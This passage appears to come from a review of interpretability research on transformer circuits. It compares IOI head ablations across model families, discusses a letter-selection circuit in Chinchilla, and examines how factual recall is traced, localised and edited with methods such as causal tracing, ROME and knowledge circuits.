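The same type of head may matter a great deal in one model and very little in another. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each use about a billion parameters per token. Xu selected groups of heads by where they attend, replaced each group's output with its average, and counted how often the right name was still the top prediction on 500 IOI prompts. The changes below are in percentage points.

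| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before ablation | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads removed | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads removed | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers removed | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads removed | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The most important type of head is different in each model. At least in OLMo and OLMoE, removing random heads doesn't have the same effect. Removing random heads from the same layers as OLMo's S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 7 points on average over ten draws, and the same test for OLMoE's name movers lowered it by less than 1 point. In Pythia, removing the previous-token heads left accuracy on the greater-than task unchanged, so their removal didn't simply break the model.

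Xu concludes that the models implement the task in different ways, but measuring accuracy exaggerates the contrast. OLMoE gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, and its accuracy was low only because other words often scored higher than both names. Removing its S-inhibition heads barely changed accuracy but cut the logit difference between the two names, the usual measure for IOI, from 3.95 to 0.95.

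Redundancy also complicates the comparison. Removing Pythia's name movers alone did no harm, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads reversed the model's preference, taking the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47. Backup heads similarly hide the importance of GPT-2 small's name movers. Two models could therefore follow the same algorithm and still respond very differently to these ablations. However, Tigges and colleagues found the expected steps in both smaller and larger Pythia models.

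Removing the five OLMoE heads with the most successor-like attention lowered accuracy on sequences such as days and months by about 2 points, while removing previous-token heads lowered it by 58. But Xu chose the five heads by their attention rather than by Gould and colleagues' test on the weights, so they may not be the model's real successor heads.

The evidence for a shared circuit is clearer for induction. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removing either the induction heads or the previous-token heads almost eliminated copying in all three models, as one would expect if they use the same two-step mechanism. The number of induction heads varied. Removing two was enough in OLMo and four in OLMoE, while copying in Pythia disappeared completely only after 11 were removed. However, these models did very badly on the test even before any heads were removed. OLMo answered only 1% correctly, or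 20 out of 2,000.

### Does the design of the attention layers matter?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that how concentrated a circuit is depends more on the attention design than on the model's size. Each head in Pythia has its own key and value matrices, while groups of heads share them in Qwen2.5 (grouped-query attention). Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of a model's performance.

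| Model | IOI | Induction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | Model fails the task |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 |

The contrast was even larger for factual recall. Pythia models needed 50 to 135 removals on facts that all of them recalled correctly, while Qwen2.5 models needed one.

The IOI counts are unreliable. Venkatesh used 500 sentences for the ablations but only 20 to score the heads. The Pythia models also had logit differences of only 0.29 to 0.55, so they typically gave the right name less than twice the probability of the wrong one. An ablation can't show much about how a model solves a task when the model barely favours the right answer. Xu measured a logit difference of 4.00 in Pythia 1B with different prompts.

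Another possible explanation for the Qwen2.5 results is that removing the critical head disrupts the model's basic processing of words. In the two larger models, the critical head for both IOI and factual recall is in the first layer, where such damage may occur. Venkatesh's control removed a head from the middle of the network, so it doesn't rule this out. Xu found that removing random first-layer heads from OLMo could also be highly destructive. Because heads in Qwen2.5 share values, a single removal can affect six or seven of them, so the counts for the two families aren't equivalent.

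Even if the difference is real, its cause is uncertain. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, and that only comparing matched models with and without grouped-query attention could isolate its effect.

### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D. It chose the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. Researchers therefore couldn't have found this circuit in the smaller model first. The study covers how Chinchilla turns an answer it has already identified into a letter, but not how it retrieves the knowledge.

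The usual methods worked at this scale. Of the model's 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. When the researchers copied these 45 components' outputs from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

The most important group, the "correct letter" heads, attend to the right label and copy it. To select that label, they use information that "content gatherer" heads carry from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt. Merullo and colleagues borrowed the term "content gatherer" from this study because heads in their colour task do a similar job, which suggests that this role also recurs across very different models.

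Lieberum and colleagues found it harder to work out what the correct letter heads match on. They could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, and suspected that these dimensions encoded a label's place in the list. If so, the compressed heads should work with any labels. The compressed heads still worked with different punctuation between the answers, but with random letters in place of A to D they recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With numbers, they seemed to contribute nothing, though Chinchilla itself did badly on those questions. The heads appear to combine a general representation of order with something specific to the usual letters.

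### How large were the models?

Only the Chinchilla study used a model with more than 12 billion parameters, and its task differed from those in the other studies. The largest models in the IOI comparisons have 7 to 8 billion.

| Claim | Models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Heads change while the IOI algorithm persists (Tigges and colleagues) | Pythia | 160 million to 2.8 billion |
| IOI and the colour task share most of their heads (Merullo and colleagues) | GPT-2 medium | About 350 million; no overlap in the top ten at 1.5 billion |
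| Successor heads recur (Gould and colleagues) | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama-2 | 31 million to 12 billion |
| Copying needs both previous-token and induction heads (Xu) | Pythia, OLMo, OLMoE | About 1 billion in use per token |
| The most important type of head for IOI differs (Xu) | Pythia, OLMo, OLMoE | About 1 billion in use per token |
| Small circuits can reproduce IOI (Rai and colleagues) | GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 | 124 million to 8 billion |
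| Circuits are more concentrated in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia (Venkatesh) | Pythia, Qwen2.5 | 160 million to 7 billion |
| Correct letter heads select the answer's label (Lieberum and colleagues) | Chinchilla | 70 billion |

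## How does recalling a fact differ from copying from the prompt?

In the sentence about Mary and John, the answer is already in the prompt. GPT-2 small only has to select the right name, and it needs no information about who Mary is. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the answer, "German", isn't in the prompt, so it has to come from the model's weights.

In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) describes two roles for weights. They can specify a pattern to detect, as when an image model combines edges into a circle, or hold content for the input to trigger, as when a feature for "Michael Jordan" activates features for basketball and the Chicago Bulls. Beckmann concedes that the same matrix multiplication can be read either way, but the difference matters in practice for circuit research. Researchers can follow a copied name from one token position to another,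 but a recalled fact first has to enter the residual stream, and an account of the circuit should explain how.

### The standard account

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, use the Merkel prompt and summarise the usual explanation, parts of which they go on to challenge. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, still treat a similar outline as the canonical one. Applied to this prompt, it has four steps:

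1. Early attention heads copy information about "Angela" to the position of "Merkel", the last token of the name.
2. MLP layers at that position add attributes of the person to the residual stream, such as "German", "politician" and "chancellor". Researchers call this enrichment.
3. Other heads carry information about the relation, "mother tongue", to the last token of the prompt, "is".
4. Later heads attend from "is" to "Merkel" and extract the attribute that the prompt asks for, which raises the logit of "German".

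The last step resembles what a name mover head does in IOI. But a name mover raises the logit of the name it attends to, while these heads attend to "Merkel" and raise the logit of "German".

Word order matters too, because a transformer can't look ahead. In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the model processes the name before it reaches the relation, so it can't yet select one attribute. It can get around this by adding many attributes at once. Hochman and colleagues note that when the relation comes second, the model can also look up facts at the relation's tokens and at the end of the prompt.

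### Restoring a fact after adding noise

The main early evidence for the second step came from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They studied GPT-2 XL using causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a counterfactual prompt. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", with three times the standard deviation of normal embeddings. This lowered the probability of "Seattle". They then restored the clean state at one token position and layer. The effect of that state is

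$$\text{indirect effect}=P(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise, one state restored})-P(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer-15 residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

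The researchers also restored an early state while keeping that token's later MLP outputs at their noisy values, and the restoration had almost no effect. This suggests that the name has to pass through those MLP layers before the rest of the model can use it. The exact layers are less certain, because using noise instead of a matched prompt can change which components appear important.

Meng and colleagues then tested their account by editing facts. They treated the second matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, as a lookup table that maps a vector for the subject, $k$, to a vector carrying its attributes, $v$. Their method, ROME, changes the matrix so that one subject gets a new output:

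$$\hat{W}k_*=v_*$$

Here $k_*$ might represent the Space Needle, and $v_*$ is a vector that makes the model answer "Paris". Of the matrices that satisfy this equation, ROME picks the one that changes other stored associations least.

| GPT-2 XL, 7,500 false facts | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the new answer on the edited prompt | 22% | 100% |
| Prefers the new answer on rephrased prompts | 25% | 96% |
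| Keeps the right answer for similar subjects | 78% | 75% |

Edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the largest effects. A single MLP layer can therefore store a new association that works across different wordings. This doesn't prove that the original fact was stored in that layer, since a strong new association could override one stored elsewhere.

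### Blocking the route to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the information reaches the end of the prompt. They used about 1,200 prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and kept only those that the model completed correctly.

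"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" reports an experiment that stopped the last token from attending to the subject, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35–45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. This suggests that the relation reaches the last token before the subject's attributes do, as the standard account says. Blocking several layers at once makes it harder for information to get around the block, though some could still arrive through other tokens.

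Geva and colleagues examined what the model had added at the subject's last token by converting the residual stream there into scores for every token in the vocabulary. They counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. This share, called the attributes rate, rose to nearly 50% in the later layers. The average embedding of the name's tokens gave only about 4% in GPT-2 XL, so most of the information wasn't there at the start.

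Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers at this position lowered the attributes rate by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. This is good evidence that MLP layers do most of the enrichment in GPT-2 XL. However, the measure includes loose associations as well as facts. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

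The evidence for extraction by attention heads is more mixed. On 68% of the prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last token ranked the right answer first, compared with 31% for MLP layers. When an attention layer did this, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so the heads weren't just passing on the strongest attribute. In 30% of these cases, a head's own weights mapped part of the subject's name to the answer. Some facts may therefore be stored in attention heads as well as MLP layers.

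The relative contributions of attention and MLP layers also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall than MLP layers at the subject's last token.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) found in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* that late attention heads in GPT-2 small carry the word "France" itself to the end of "The capital of France is", and a later MLP layer pushes the result towards "Paris". One of the two main heads that carry the country, head 10.0, is also a name mover in the IOI circuit, so the same head can take part in both copying and recall. The other, head 9.8, can already map some countries to their capitals, so the attention and MLP steps overlap.

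### Contributions that add up

The standard account suggests that the extracting heads pick out the requested attribute and leave the rest. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found something less selective in Pythia 2.8B. A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so they could measure how much of its effect on the logits came from the subject and how much from the relation. For prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four mechanisms at the last token:

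- Subject heads attend to the subject and promote its attributes, whatever the prompt asks for. Even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still promotes "basketball".
- Relation heads attend to words like "country" and promote many countries, regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both and combine the two effects.
- MLP layers also promote many countries, without favouring the right one.

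Each mechanism raises the right answer's logit, but most don't raise it above all the others on their own. The invented numbers below show how adding the mechanisms' contributions to the logits of three possible answers can still put the right one on top.

| Contribution (invented numbers) | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
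| Mixed heads | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| MLP layers | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Sum | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

The subject heads and mixed heads each favour "Rome", which fits the Colosseum but isn't a country. The relation heads and MLP layers each favour "Spain", the wrong country. Only "Italy" gets substantial support from all four, so its total score is the highest. It beats "Rome" by 1.8, which makes it about six times as probable. In the real model, mixed heads often favour the right answer on their own.

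Removing any one row still leaves "Italy" in first place if the other contributions stay fixed, so an ablation test that only counts right answers would miss all four mechanisms.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it depends on which wrong answer researchers choose. With "Spain" as the wrong answer, the relation heads score 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3 and look slightly harmful. With "Rome", they score 1.5 and look important, while the subject heads now score −0.5. Chughtai and colleagues make a related criticism of the IOI study, which left out how the model determines that a name should come next.

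They speculate that combining several simple circuits is easier for models than learning one with more steps. Their evidence comes from a small, handwritten set of facts. They counted an answer as correct if the right word was among the model's top ten predictions, although it usually came first.

### Why the lookup is hard to explain

None of these experiments shows how the MLP layers turn a name into attributes. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this step neuron by neuron. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom Pythia 2.8B gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

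The team at Google DeepMind showed that the first two layers bring together the tokens of an athlete's name, MLP layers 2 to 6 look up the sport, and later heads, especially head 16.20, extract it. They built a simple linear readout from the weights of head 16.20, and at layer 16 it identified the sport for 98% of the athletes. They then removed the text before the name and averaged out all attention from layer 2 onwards. After layer 6, the readout was still right 85% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The model therefore looks up the sport when it processes the name, even if no earlier text mentions sport.

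That left five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons. These layers can't treat the first name and surname separately. If each contributed its own amount to a score for basketball, then

$$s(\text{Michael Jordan})+s(\text{Tim Duncan})=s(\text{Michael Duncan})+s(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

The first two are famous basketball players, but swapping their surnames shouldn't produce two more. The layers must respond to the combination of names.

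The Google DeepMind team found evidence against the simplest explanation of recall, in which individual neurons recognise particular full names and add everything the model has learned about each person. If this were right, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Michael Jordan. The team tested nine facts about him and found almost no correlation between the neurons that mattered for different facts, except for one pair whose answers were both years. Cutting the connections between the MLP layers also hurt performance, which should not happen if the layers work in parallel, as this explanation implies.

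The researchers' second idea was that earlier layers scramble each name into a distinctive code, and later layers look up the code. If so, a readout of the sport should fail until the lookup begins. Instead, its accuracy rose fairly gradually from layer to layer. This ruled out a clean split between the two stages, but the researchers couldn't rule out a version in which they overlap.

One neuron responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. Ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to unrelated text, including "External links" on Wikipedia, and it accounts for only a small part of the lookup.

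*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and also found that recall depends on several layers together. No single MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03. Restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 together recovered 0.78, and adding the first attention layer raised this to 0.94.

The Google DeepMind team argues that pure memorisation may not have a circuit that people can understand. The IOI circuit is understandable because its intermediate steps represent meaningful properties, such as "this name has occurred twice", that apply to many sentences. But knowing which team LeBron James plays for is almost no help in predicting Donovan Mitchell's team. If no general property helps, the intermediate steps have nothing meaningful to represent, and the only full explanation is the list of names and answers.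 This conceptual argument doesn't rule out that the computation is organised in some way nobody has found.

Many facts are partly predictable. English plurals usually end in "s", but a model has to memorise "children". A person's mother tongue is probably also partly predictable, because a model could often guess it from the name. A circuit that appears to recall Merkel's language might partly be recognising that her name looks German.

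### One rule and many separate facts

The IOI rule works for any pair of names, so the model doesn't need a new mechanism for each one. But storing more facts requires more capacity. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* proves that the number of associations a linear or MLP memory can hold grows in proportion to its number of parameters. A fact and its reverse can also be stored separately. Using ROME to change a model's answer about the Space Needle's location doesn't change its answer about Seattle's iconic landmark.

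Some parts of recall are general. For example, head 16.20 helps extract the sport for many athletes. But in the study by Chughtai and colleagues, another head in the same model extracted only basketball. So a circuit for one fact may explain how the model handles similar questions, but not how it looks up their answers. The greater-than task also draws on the weights, but one rule covers every year in that task.

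*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts like "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie →". The examples identify the relation, but the answer has to come from memory. The paper's theoretical model is a one-layer transformer whose MLP layer already contains the facts and whose attention is then trained to use them. Eight training sequences were often enough for this. The learned attention pattern differs from an induction head's because it has to combine each person with their country to infer the relation, instead of finding an earlier match to copy.

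These differences affect how researchers should choose counterfactual prompts. In IOI, they can change which name is repeated, and the prompt determines the new answer. For a fact, they also need to check what the model has memorised. Hochman and colleagues replace "Angela Merkel" with "Bill Gates", whose name has the same number of tokens, and check that the model's answer changes to "English". Another German speaker would be a poor choice, because researchers can't use patching to find where "German" comes from if both prompts lead to it. To find components that respond to "mother tongue", they need a second counterfactual that keeps the person and changes the question, such as "The birthplace of Angela Merkel is".

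| | Copying a name (IOI) | Recalling a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Where the answer comes from | The prompt | The weights |
| Role of MLP layers | Essential, but the published circuit leaves them unexplained | Supply most of the subject's attributes in the standard account |
| Is there a general rule? | Yes, choose the name that isn't repeated | For gathering the name and extracting the answer, but not for most of the lookup |
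| Good counterfactual prompt | Same sentence with a different name repeated, or with three different names | Same question about a similar subject with a different answer that the model has memorised, plus a different question about the same subject |

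## What do circuit methods find when applied to facts?

A circuit search needs only a prompt and a measurable answer, so researchers can run one on "The official language of France is" as easily as on the sentence about Mary and John. These searches find small sets of components that can produce a fact, but they often find more than one set for the same fact. Knowing where a fact seems to be stored also helps little in changing it.

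### Knowledge circuits

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, ran ACDC, the edge-by-edge search of Conmy and colleagues, on GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters. For each edge $e$, they replaced what it carried with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer $o$ fell, given the subject $s$ and the relation $r$:

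$$S(e)=\log p_{G}(o\mid s,r)-\log p_{G\setminus e}(o\mid s,r)$$

They deleted the edge if the fall was below a threshold between 0.005 and 0.02. They called what remained a knowledge circuit. Finding the circuit for each type of knowledge in GPT-2 medium took one to two days of computing.

They searched for a separate circuit for each of 14 types of knowledge, using examples where the model already ranked the right answer among its top ten predictions. They then ran each circuit alone on those examples and on held-out ones of the same type. For GPT-2 medium, the table gives the share of examples with the right answer in the top ten.

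| Type of knowledge | Search examples: full model | Search examples: circuit | Held-out examples: full model | Held-out examples: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's language | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Person's native language | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Landmark's country | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Country's capital | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colour of a fruit's inside | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
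| Average of all 14 types | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The circuits contain less than a tenth of the model's edges and keep, on average, about three-quarters of its performance on the examples used to find them. Some circuits keep all of it, but one for facts about fruit loses most of it. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on the held-out examples.

On some held-out facts, the circuit did much better than the full model. Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit contains the knowledge and that noise from other components normally hides it. The circuit may instead mostly promote the right kind of word. A circuit that ranked the ten most common languages highest for every country would often have the right one in its top ten. The samples are also small. The dataset has only 24 facts about countries' languages, half of them used for testing, so the jump from 0.16 for the full model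 to 0.75 for the circuit comes from about seven facts. Elsewhere, the paper lists all 24 as facts for which GPT-2 medium ranks the right answer in its top ten, which is hard to reconcile with a held-out score of 0.16.

The heads in these circuits resemble those that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia. On the prompt about France, head 14.7 is a "mover head" that attends from the last token to "France", and head 14.13 is a "relation head" that attends to "language" and promotes related words. MLP layer 17 reads from both, and after this layer "French" is the top candidate at the last token. Removing mover heads made "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" more likely, so the model still favoured languages, but its prediction of which one was less certain. Removing relation heads made filler words such as "a" and "that" more likely.

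Head 14.7 seems to extract the answer, unlike the heads that Lv and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which mostly carry the country's name. Its output already favours "French", and "France" never becomes a likely word at the last token. This evidence comes from converting intermediate vectors into word scores, which Yao and colleagues say can be misleading in early layers.

Some heads appear in the circuits for more than one type of fact. Head 21.12 is in the circuits for which country a city is in, which country a name suggests, and official languages. Head 7.14 is in the circuits for official languages and currencies.

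### Edited facts and wrong answers

Yao and colleagues also studied how editing a fact changes a circuit. Before the edit, GPT-2 medium couldn't complete "Platform Controller Hub was created by" with "Intel". Head 15.3 attended to "Controller" and promoted that word. After an edit with ROME, which rewrites one MLP matrix, the same head promoted "Intel". ROME had added the answer at the subject's position, and the existing head read it from there.

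Ordinary fine-tuning of the first MLP layer was cruder. It made that layer promote "Intel" so strongly that "Intel" was the top candidate from the start. Both edits also affected the model's answer to another question, and it tended to say that Intel had created Windows Server.

The model also failed to combine edited facts with other facts. When the researchers changed the fashion designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China, the model answered "China" even when they asked for the official currency of his home country. A mover head that had extracted the currency before the edit now extracted "China" instead.

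The researchers traced one mistaken answer, in which the model completed "The official currency of Malaysia is called" with "Malaysian". Both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" gained support in the early and middle layers, but head 15.10 then promoted "Malaysian", and later layers didn't correct it. This suggests that a model can contain the right answer and still not output it. Showing that the head caused the error would require redirecting it and checking whether the model then answered "Ringgit".

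### Which layers does one fact need?

ACDC selects which connections to keep but doesn't show how much processing a name needs before the model can answer. Hochman and colleagues studied this one fact at a time in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model, they took 2,000 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements, and kept only those whose answer was a single token that the model predicted correctly.

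Their method has two operations. The first, locking, finds the layer after which the name needs no further processing. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the researchers copy the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer into every later layer at the same positions, so those vectors stop changing while the rest of the prompt runs as normal. They repeat this from the lowest layer upwards until the model answers "German", which first happens at layer 9 in their illustration.

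The second operation, isolating, tests which of the earlier layers the model needs. It uses activations from the counterfactual prompt about Bill Gates, where the answer is "English":

1. Send Merkel's initial embedding directly to a later layer, and fill the skipped layers at the name's position with Gates's activations. Later tokens that look at the name in those layers see only Gates.
2. Find the longest jump that still gives "German". A jump to layer 5 fails and the model says "English", but a jump to layer 4 works.
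3. Run layer 4 on Merkel's embedding, send its output to a later layer, and again look for the longest jump that works. This time it is to layer 8.
4. Stop when locking the name after the latest layer gives the right answer, or when the search reaches layer 9.

The result is a list of layers, here 4 and 8, that is enough for the model to get "German" from Merkel's name. Hochman and colleagues call this a minimal path, meaning that the model needs every layer on it, though a shorter path may exist.

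On average, the path ended at about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. Nearly all paths needed several layers, so a single layer rarely looked up the fact alone. The paper's title calls retrieval "non-contiguous", which describes Qwen better than Llama. Paths skipped at least one layer in 78.6% of cases in Qwen but only 33.1% in Llama, where most paths used every layer up to the end point and the average path skipped 0.7 layers.

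The name's vector may not contain "German" by the early end point, because locking freezes only the name and the model can still do further processing at later tokens. It could carry the information that the person is Merkel to those tokens and look up her language there, much as Lv and colleagues found for capitals. The name's final state was also often not enough by itself. When the researchers supplied it to all later layers but put Gates's activations in all the earlier ones, Llama failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56%. In those cases, the model also needed information from the name's earlier states.

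### Other paths to the same fact

To look for alternative paths, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the layer identified by locking. They found a different path for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen.

| Average per fact | Llama, first path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, first path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
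| Layer where the path ends | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

In about a third of cases, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other also still produced the right answer. Sometimes one layer in the first path performed the same function as several layers in the alternative.

As with the many circuits for IOI, finding a path that works doesn't show that the model normally uses it. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the deeper paths may play no part in an undisturbed run and could be remnants of training. The search always takes the longest jump available, so it favours late layers once the researchers remove the limit. The depth also depends on what fills the skipped layers. When the researchers filled them with earlier states of the same name instead of Gates's activations, the alternative paths ended about three to four layers later,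 although their average length barely changed.

They regard the number of paths as a lower bound, because a step-by-step search misses many combinations. This is reasonable for counting the routes that can produce the fact, but the model could use fewer. The method also treats each layer as a unit, so it can't show whether the layer's attention or its MLP was necessary.

### Finding a fact and changing it

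If a fact is stored in particular layers, those should be the best layers to edit. Meng and colleagues supported their account of recall by showing that causal tracing and editing both pointed to the middle layers on average. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the two methods also agree for individual facts.

They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one by restoring groups of five MLP layers. Many facts seemed to be stored outside layers 4–9, the range that editors usually target. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at various layers and measured success as a share of the largest possible increase in its probability:

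$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false})-p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1-p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}$$

If an edit raises the false answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.97, the score is 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97.

At layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

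One reason to be cautious is that ROME scored above 96% at every layer the researchers tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held when they measured success on reworded prompts or similar subjects, and when they used other editing methods or GPT-2 XL. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, in case tracing was more useful for those edits. Tracing helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's embedding, a task designed to resemble tracing. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

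Causal tracing still has some use despite this finding, since it correctly picked out the subject's last token as a good position to edit, at least on average. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a normal run carries the information, which can differ from where an intervention can change the answer. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several others have accumulated. The Intel example fits this, because the existing head picked up whatever ROME had put at the subject's position.

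Hochman and colleagues propose a related explanation. If a name has to pass through several transformations before the model can use it, an edit at any of those stages could work, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. They didn't test this with edits. A direct test would compare editing each fact at layers on its path with editing it at layers the path skips. The explanation may be incomplete, because ROME worked in GPT-J as late as layer 25 of 28, whereas the paths in Llama and Qwen usually ended in the first third of the model. Those are different models, but edits that late look more like overriding an answer than changing a step in its retrieval.

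Where tracing locates a fact can also depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring and editing facts, traced "Paris" to layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. These are only a few examples, but if they are typical, a fact can't be reliably assigned to a single layer.

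Newer results are more mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing and editing in two models that fill in masked words. Tracing effects and editing success had a correlation across layers of 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested. The high correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares typical results at each layer, while they asked whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit that fact. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports better edits from selecting individual neurons than from methods based on causal tracing, with some loss of fluency. Localisation might therefore be more useful at a finer scale than whole layers.

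### Do all model families use the same layers?

Most of the evidence that early MLP layers add facts about a subject came from GPT models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* compared 17 GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models using 100 CounterFact facts. The DeepSeek models aren't an independent family, because they are Qwen or Llama models trained further on DeepSeek's outputs. They mostly behaved like the models they came from.

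The first test was causal tracing. Restoring early MLP layers at the subject's last token had the largest effect in GPT-2 XL and in the smallest Llama model. In the corresponding Qwen and Qwen-based DeepSeek models, restoring early attention layers had a notably large effect.

In a second test, which had a different result, the researchers restored the subject's state but kept the output of selected attention or MLP layers corrupted, then measured how much this reduced the benefit of the restoration.

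| Model | Benefit lost with attention corrupted | Benefit lost with MLP corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, MLP layers matter far more than attention layers in all four models, including the two that were supposed to rely on attention. The researchers argue that information can bypass a corrupted attention layer, so the test underestimates how much attention matters.

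They therefore ran a third test, which zeroed five consecutive attention or MLP layers at the subject's last token. They measured the effect on a version of Geva and colleagues' attributes rate, which is the share of top words at that token that relate to the subject. Their version also counts words with a similar meaning. In Qwen models, removing early attention layers greatly lowered the rate. But the attributes rate includes loose associations, and zeroing several early layers could also damage basic processing of the name.

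Together, the tests suggest that Qwen models use early attention more than GPT models do, but they don't suggest that attention replaces the MLP layers. The difference between model families is also inconsistent. GPT-2 Large showed a strong effect of early attention in the first test, as did a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in the third.

The difference remained when the researchers used single-token subjects, so it wasn't explained by attention having to gather the several tokens of a longer name. The size of the MLP layers, the number of heads, the attention design and the vocabulary size didn't explain it either. For instance, Llama and Qwen both use grouped-query attention but differed in where recall was concentrated. Differences in training could be a cause, but the researchers didn't test this.

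### Reciting a passage from memory

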